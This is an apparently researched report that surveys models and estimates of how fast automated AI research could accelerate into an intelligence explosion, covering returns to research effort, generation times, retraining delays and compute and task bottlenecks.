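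The adjustments matter more than the data, since they first raise the estimate well above the threshold and then lower it to a range that spans the threshold. The image-recognition data also measure the cost of training a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. These costs often fall together, but not necessarily at the same rate.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r for Epoch AI in 2025, covering image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central values were between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

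Ho and Whitfill think the data are too weak to settle the question. They counted published papers to measure research effort, but ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use a method of connecting the layers of a neural network that came largely from work on image recognition, and a count of papers about language leaves out that work. If effort across all the relevant fields grew more slowly than the count, the true r would be higher. To measure research output, they had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume it was constant.

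Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold. They assumed that computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, which would mean total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r slightly less than 1. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. If experiments also need computing that extra AI labour can only partly replace, all of their estimates could fall below 1.

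Ho and Whitfill suggested experiments to get better evidence. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and count the useful improvements each group found. This would directly test how much of past progress came from people and how much from their chips.

### How far and how fast

An r above 1 says little about how large an explosion would be. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate its size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays fixed. They ran the simulation many times with different values for four inputs:

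| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress from automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Automation supplies 900 times as much labour in this scenario but speeds up software progress only eightfold at the median, because researchers duplicate work and still need computing power for experiments. Most of the methods Davidson and Houlden tried gave larger speed-ups, often between 10 and 28 times. They chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

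Their value for r starts from the same image-recognition data as Eth and Davidson's, so the two results are not independent. They changed it in five steps:

| Reason for the change | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
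| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The change from 1.4 to 2.8 decides the result. It assumes that using a doubling of efficiency to train a more capable model is as useful as having four times as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a slightly lower value, and studies of human productivity suggested a higher one. Without this step, the calculation would end at about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden made a separate estimate of 1 to 2 for efficiency alone, but did not apply the last three reductions to it.

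Davidson and Houlden estimated how far software could improve by comparing AI with the brain. A person learns over a lifetime with very roughly 10^24 computing operations. If the first AI to automate research needed 10^28 for training, its training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. It could probably then improve further, because a person learns from little data for the size of the brain, and much of that data is irrelevant to the person's work. Davidson and Houlden guessed that training at the limit would be 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as human learning. They considered this estimate massively uncertain, and no one has yet tested it directly with an AI system.

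Davidson and Houlden's main estimate is a chance of about 60 percent that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They estimate a chance of about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten years. These figures measure total progress at recent rates, including progress from adding more chips. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of total progress equals six years of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

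In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, measured in doublings. By then, with the other inputs also at their medians, the pace of progress has risen only about 30 percent above the initial eightfold speed-up, and it falls after that. So in the middle of the range, most of the extra progress comes from automation itself and only a little from the feedback loop. The more extreme results require a higher r and more distant limits.

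Davidson and Houlden also give a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate at all after the initial jump, because 58 percent of the distribution they chose for r lies above 1. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the exact numbers. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about 32 percent, probably because that version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

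### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

These estimates start after AI has automated all of AI research. Tadepalli asks whether automation is advancing fast enough to cause an explosion even if people always keep some of the tasks. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough:

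- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

A 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1 in this model, so the remaining human tasks limit overall output. The higher σ is, the easier the capability condition is to meet.

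Gains in AI's efficiency can't make up for a lasting shortage of progress in automating new tasks, or the reverse. If AI becomes much more efficient but takes over new tasks slowly, the tasks it has not yet taken over limit the pace of research. Taking over tasks quickly without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips, and the same total amount of AI labour, over more tasks.

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two versions of r:

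- Efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β
- Capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Progress accelerates in the long run only if the smaller of the efficiency returns and the capability returns is above 1. The efficiency returns are close to the r that Eth and Davidson estimated. The capability returns measure how quickly automation raises the limit that human tasks place on research.

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns by combining four measures of progress, including the falling price of getting a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. These measures imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of these growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

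There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli used data on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46 percent of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

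With σ at 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

An explosion occurred in the 49 percent of simulations where both returns were above 1. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is stronger, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and this comparison doesn't depend on exactly where either falls relative to 1.

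The central estimate for efficiency is so close to the threshold that lowering it by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model. The data are not that precise. The staff growth figures cover the period since late 2022, while the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025. The capability estimate also depends on how well METR's software and research tasks represent AI research. If long research projects differ in kind from long test tasks, AI systems with longer time horizons may automate less work than Tadepalli assumes.

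The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. It counts AI becoming better than any person at a task only as a gain in efficiency, equivalent to doing the task adequately at a lower cost. That may be reasonable for writing routine code, but it is much less reasonable for choosing what to investigate.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Choosing what to investigate is central to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to that scenario, divided takeoff into stages. For each one, they guessed how long people would need to reach the next without help from AI, using a fixed amount of computing. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work:

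| Milestone | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | – | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

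Each stage would take people about five times as long as the one before. But research also speeds up, about fivefold at first, then tenfold, then eightfold, so AI does 19 years of human work in about four months and the next 95 years of work in about five months. The takeoff lasts about a year at the median, with no increase in the computing used for training.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence was very wide, running from June 2027 to after 2100, and they later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Researchers can compare the first stage with existing work, but nobody has observed anything like the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one.

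In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model*. The model first estimates when AI will automate all coding, then how quickly AI will develop "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding eventually stops helping much because researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, but better taste makes each experiment more valuable. A software-driven explosion therefore requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, much as r has to be above 1 in the simpler models.

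In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 30 percent less time than the last. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But AI Futures Project found that doublings got faster in 38 percent of its simulations, and in 17 percent they shortened at least as quickly as in the old forecast. The new model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so takeoff can be fast even when better taste alone would not sustain it.

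Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI could help design and make chips.

The revision also delayed the expected start of takeoff. With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it reaches that level. The group had not realised that its earlier timeline model left out diminishing returns to software research. Including them made early automation much less powerful in the model, because each further gain in efficiency took more work.

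Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update shortened its timelines slightly. These changes concern when takeoff might start, and an earlier start is not direct evidence of a faster takeoff. But the group's model links the two, because conditions that make AI useful for coding research sooner also tend to make it more useful later.

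METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If computing and algorithms continue to improve at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. This suggests that very large gains do not depend on the most dramatic assumptions about AI researchers, but it does not show that software alone could produce such gains, because computing also keeps growing in the model.

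### The input behind the disagreement

Most of the disagreement is over how much useful research a given improvement in software adds. In the AI Futures Model, this depends mainly on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute rises. Kokotajlo's median for this input is 3.0, while a colleague uses 2.1. When AI Futures Project compared their forecasts, it found that changing only this input in Kokotajlo's forecast to 2.1 lengthened the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. The group based its estimates on how quickly AI went from ordinary to top human performance in other skills. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, because the results of a research decision can take months to appear and are often hard to judge.

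In Tadepalli's model, the corresponding uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest.

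The available measurements of efficiency differ by a factor of more than ten. Three of Tadepalli's four sources imply growth of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times a year. The fourth comes from researchers who retrained old language-model designs with and without particular improvements. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help more as computing increases. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale.

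That distinction is especially important when the number of chips is fixed, because some past gains may have appeared only as developers moved to larger training runs. If efficiency grew by 9 percent a year while research effort rose at its recent pace, r_E would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

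## How long each round of improvement takes

In the growth equations behind the estimates of r, progress is continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system, test the result and start using it. The speed of the feedback loop depends on how long these steps take together.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the generation time and argues that most models neglect it. He compares AI improving itself to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are so short that people hear a smooth rise, and a continuous equation describes it well. Steps in AI can last months,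 in which case a continuous equation can be badly wrong.

### Growth in steps

Suppose AI starts at level 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, a stepwise version of the p = 2 curve. If every round takes three months, AI reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year, and about 3.3 million three months later. The continuous curve would have reached infinity after the first three months, but the stepwise version stays finite because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount. So if generation time is fixed, or cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot be singular, however large each step is.

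Growth can be singular if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The Zeno condition: generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

The proof covers three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, AI completes only finitely many rounds by any date, so its level is finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, there is a level that AI never passes, however many rounds it completes. If both conditions hold, AI completes infinitely many rounds before a certain date, and for any given level, one of those rounds takes AI past it.

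Growth that far exceeds one condition but misses the other is still not singular. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and each round multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after about two years, but the growth is not singular because the rounds shrink slightly too slowly. In another of Ord's examples, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about a century to reach infinity and gains only about 7.2 in the first seven years.

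Anyone living through these two cases would find the non-singular one far more dramatic. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an explosion would be, and Ord does not present it as one. He notes that a tenfold speed-up could also be dangerous, even though it leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

Doubling times can also keep falling without growth being singular. If AI's monthly growth rate started at 10 percent and rose by 10 percentage points each month, AI would improve about 310-fold in the first year and about 80-million-fold in two years, but its level would be finite at every date.

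### When rounds stop getting shorter

Suppose that AI doubles in ability each round, and that the first four rounds take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. If the rounds kept halving in length, ability would become infinite after four years, as in Solomonoff's model. The table compares this with a case where no round can be shorter than 0.25 years:

| Years since the start | Rounds keep getting shorter | Rounds stop shrinking at 0.25 years |
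|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

Ability settles into four doublings a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. That is far faster than the first round's 41 percent a year, but the rate stays constant, so there is no singularity.

Ord finds this kind of path plausible and divides it into four phases:

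- Phase 0: human researchers drive exponential growth.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates.
- Phase 2: the rounds stop getting shorter, and growth is exponential again at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
- Phase 3: AI approaches some limit, and growth levels off.

Phase 2 is exponential only if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount, ability rises in a straight line. If the factor keeps rising, as in the squaring example, growth keeps accelerating even though the rounds stay the same length. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but not, on its own, further acceleration. Rounds could also get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time.

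According to a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His paper is about which kinds of explosive growth are possible, so it does not establish this. In the paper, he also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out singular growth, which depends on how the loop behaves later. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, both for training new models and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

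### Measures that reach infinity

The choice of how to measure progress can also make a curve appear to approach a singularity, as in Hutter's chess example. Suppose an AI agent's success rate on one kind of task rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. The average number of tasks per failure then rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the agent stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, but the success rate only reaches 100 percent. The agent may still be bad at every other kind of task.

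Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity came only from their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon has a similar problem. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long the tasks were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce good results in fields where nobody can easily check the answers.

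Choosing between a measure and its logarithm matters less. The choice can decide whether growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether it is singular, because if one becomes infinite at a finite date, so does the other.

### From seconds to decades

AI can improve itself through several loops at once, and their lengths differ enormously. The table combines examples from Ord with estimates that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*:

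| What AI improves | Approximate length of a round |
|---|---|
| The software tools around an agent | from seconds |
| An existing model, through further training or better methods of use | from about a day |
| A new leading model, trained from scratch | three months for the training run alone |
| Chip designs | weeks to start production, about a year to make as many chips as already exist |
| The number of chip factories | years |
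| The technology for printing chips | up to decades |

The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of useful changes quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which took about four hours per round, was one such loop.

A training run is also only part of the round that produces a new model. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). In early 2025, a company's leading models were one to two years apart, several times the length of a run.

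The hardware loop may take longer as computing clusters grow. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. If so, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends suggest.

### Retraining from scratch

If each new generation of AI models takes several months to train, retraining might prevent software progress from accelerating at all. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it.

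One central estimate is that software must double in efficiency about five times before AI can do software research twice as fast. To halve the length of a whole round of improvement, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the same computing. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay in extreme scenarios where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because it raises the number to two.

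If this pattern continued for 36 software doublings, progress would be 64 times as fast and a 90-day training run would take about a day and a half. Those 36 doublings are most of the roughly 40 that Davidson and colleagues think software has left. Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time without generation times approaching zero, which makes Forethought's conclusion compatible with Ord's theorem.

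Forethought also simulated a more sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the simulated AI then takes to reach infinity, which in reality would mean some earlier limit:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
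|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about two to three and a half times as long. Part of this delay comes from the set-up, because the versions with retraining spend half their computing on training and only half on research. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI can make large gains without retraining.

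Epoch AI found in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this trend to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms.

Developers have chosen longer runs to get better models, so the trend does not show that short runs are impossible. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days. One Microsoft site could already do 23 runs of that size in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025). That figure measures the site's total capacity, so a single run could finish in just over a day only if developers could spread it efficiently across the whole site.

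Developers can also improve the same model repeatedly through further training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back an explosion.

Companies can also lengthen a round deliberately. Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

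### Three types of explosion

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the loops involved. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also does the research behind better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the chip factories, run them and supply their materials.

| Type | Slowest step in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
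|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a model | about 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI technology | many months to make new chips | about 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full stack | years to build factories | about 90% | 10^23 times |

These very rough estimates leave out regulation and conflict. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns are less likely to diminish. Software research has no simple way to double its output, but twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. Even a small improvement in the robots is then enough to make growth accelerate, as long as natural resources remain available.

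A failed software explosion would therefore not rule out a later one. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios. In the gradual one, only the full-stack loop is strong enough to drive an explosion, and growth starts at about its 2020–2024 pace. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware loops before progress slows.

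The type of explosion also affects who controls it. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. A full-stack explosion would depend on mines, power plants and factories in many countries, and could give a larger role to China and the Gulf states.

In 2014 Bostrom used "fast takeoff" to mean a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now consider that very unlikely, because training takes time and the supply of chips is limited. But they think progress could eventually become about 100 times as fast as it has been recently, with effective compute doubling every day or so.

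### Technology and industry

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how quickly other fields would follow. They use the Jones equation to estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human effort, or about ten-millionfold in total. The simple model then gives more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

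Experiments that have to happen one after another could greatly reduce this figure. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, in which each extra researcher is less useful because the remaining work can't happen in parallel. The same ten-millionfold increase then raises the pace only slightly more than tenfold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, but they still think it is likely, partly because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics lag behind.

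People would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through normal technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Industry would probably take longer to accelerate, because a new high-tech factory or power plant takes about one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years and used three-quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would grow by 75 percent every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

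Robots might multiply faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock and replaces five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. Even after running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months, so reinvesting the income could double the number of robots in about that time. But the return would fall if having many more robots pushed down the price of their work, and factories might not be able to build them that quickly.

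MacAskill and Moorhouse use fruit flies to set an upper limit on how quickly self-copying factories could multiply. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, yet in ideal conditions their total mass can double in less than a week. This shows that complicated machines can reproduce quickly. But factories would need planning permission, and they would have to mine and refine their own materials, whereas flies feed on material that other organisms have already made.

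## Compute, hard-to-automate tasks and other limits

Long training runs and slow factories limit the speed of the feedback loop. The loop might also fail to accelerate if it runs short of something that extra AI labour cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies need computing power for experiments, for the AI systems that do the research and for training new models. They also need data, and people for any tasks that AI can't do. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop.

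### Computing power for experiments

Suppose two laboratories each acquire 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. In the first, researchers can predict which ideas will fail without running experiments, and design small tests for the rest. In the second, nobody can tell whether an idea works without trying it in a large training run, so most of the new researchers wait for chips.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, measures this difference. If labour and computing start out equally important, research output rises as follows:

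| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (thought can largely replace experiments) | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1/2 (thought mostly cannot replace them) | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines this idea with the Jones equation to find when software alone could produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher because labour is only part of research effort. If computing counts for two-thirds of that effort, r must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

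They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the estimate depends on how strongly companies responded. If a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing leads companies to use 2 percent more of it per employee, σ is 2.

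Whitfill and Wu made the calculation in two ways, comparing labour with raw computing power and with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading models. They used the second measure because larger models may need larger experiments.

| Data used | σ for raw computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
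| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with another measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises. So the raw-computing estimate is compatible with a software explosion, while the near-frontier estimate nearly rules one out.

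The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but leading models come to need 1,000 times as many calculations, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. When price is measured per calculation, companies seem to have bought more computing because it became cheaper, but when it is measured per experiment, they seem to have paid ever higher prices because their researchers could not do without it.

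Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on computing, which suggests a very different ratio. The raw-computing estimate also drops below 1 when Whitfill and Wu measure computing prices another way.

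The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Better algorithms don't directly solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for leading models in the same proportion. More informative small experiments could solve it. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably shows what will work, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But a one-off gain like this only makes research faster. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but consider it unclear how much they will be able to learn about ever larger models from small experiments.

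### Improvements that need scale

Past progress gives some reason to doubt the results of small-scale tests. The lowest of Tadepalli's efficiency estimates comes from a retraining study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The study tested improvements in small language models, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Together, all the improvements tested cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

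Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach an easy target, and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the scale of training in 2023, the reduction there is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data reduces the computing needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain that the researchers can account for. In the current version of their paper, that total is 3,360-fold, about half the figure that Tadepalli used. An earlier estimate by other researchers was 22,000-fold.

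The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design serves as the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same change, which doubles their efficiency. The series appears to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because it stays twice as efficient as they are. An improvement that helps only at large scale may also look useless in a small test, so a company with too few chips might never discover it.

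This is less discouraging for a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips. A developer still using LSTMs with a 2023 compute budget could have cut the compute it needed for training 352-fold by changing the design, without buying more chips. AI researchers might find a comparable improvement at the scale of today's models, but they could not count on the extra saving that used to come each year from larger training runs.

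The 352-fold figure is itself a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading models of 2023. The study also leaves out improvements made since then, including the training methods behind reasoning models.

### Hard-to-automate tasks

If nobody can speed up a tenth of the work in a research project, the whole project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. The gains are smaller if the rest of the work only becomes faster by some finite factor:

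| Share of the work that cannot be sped up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times |

If a tenth of the work is not yet automated, making the rest 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster hardly changes the overall speed. Automating most of the remaining tenth would help much more. Tadepalli's capability condition concerns whether automation advances fast enough to outpace diminishing returns.

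In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth won't accelerate much unless machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They divided production into tasks that either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their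 productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future economic growth, letting automation speed up the search for ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If AI broadly follows the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary and cover the whole economy. AI research is mostly digital, so machines could take over its weak links much sooner than those in construction or nursing.

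*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds faster progress because it links several fields of research. Better software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other fields, and a singularity follows within six years.

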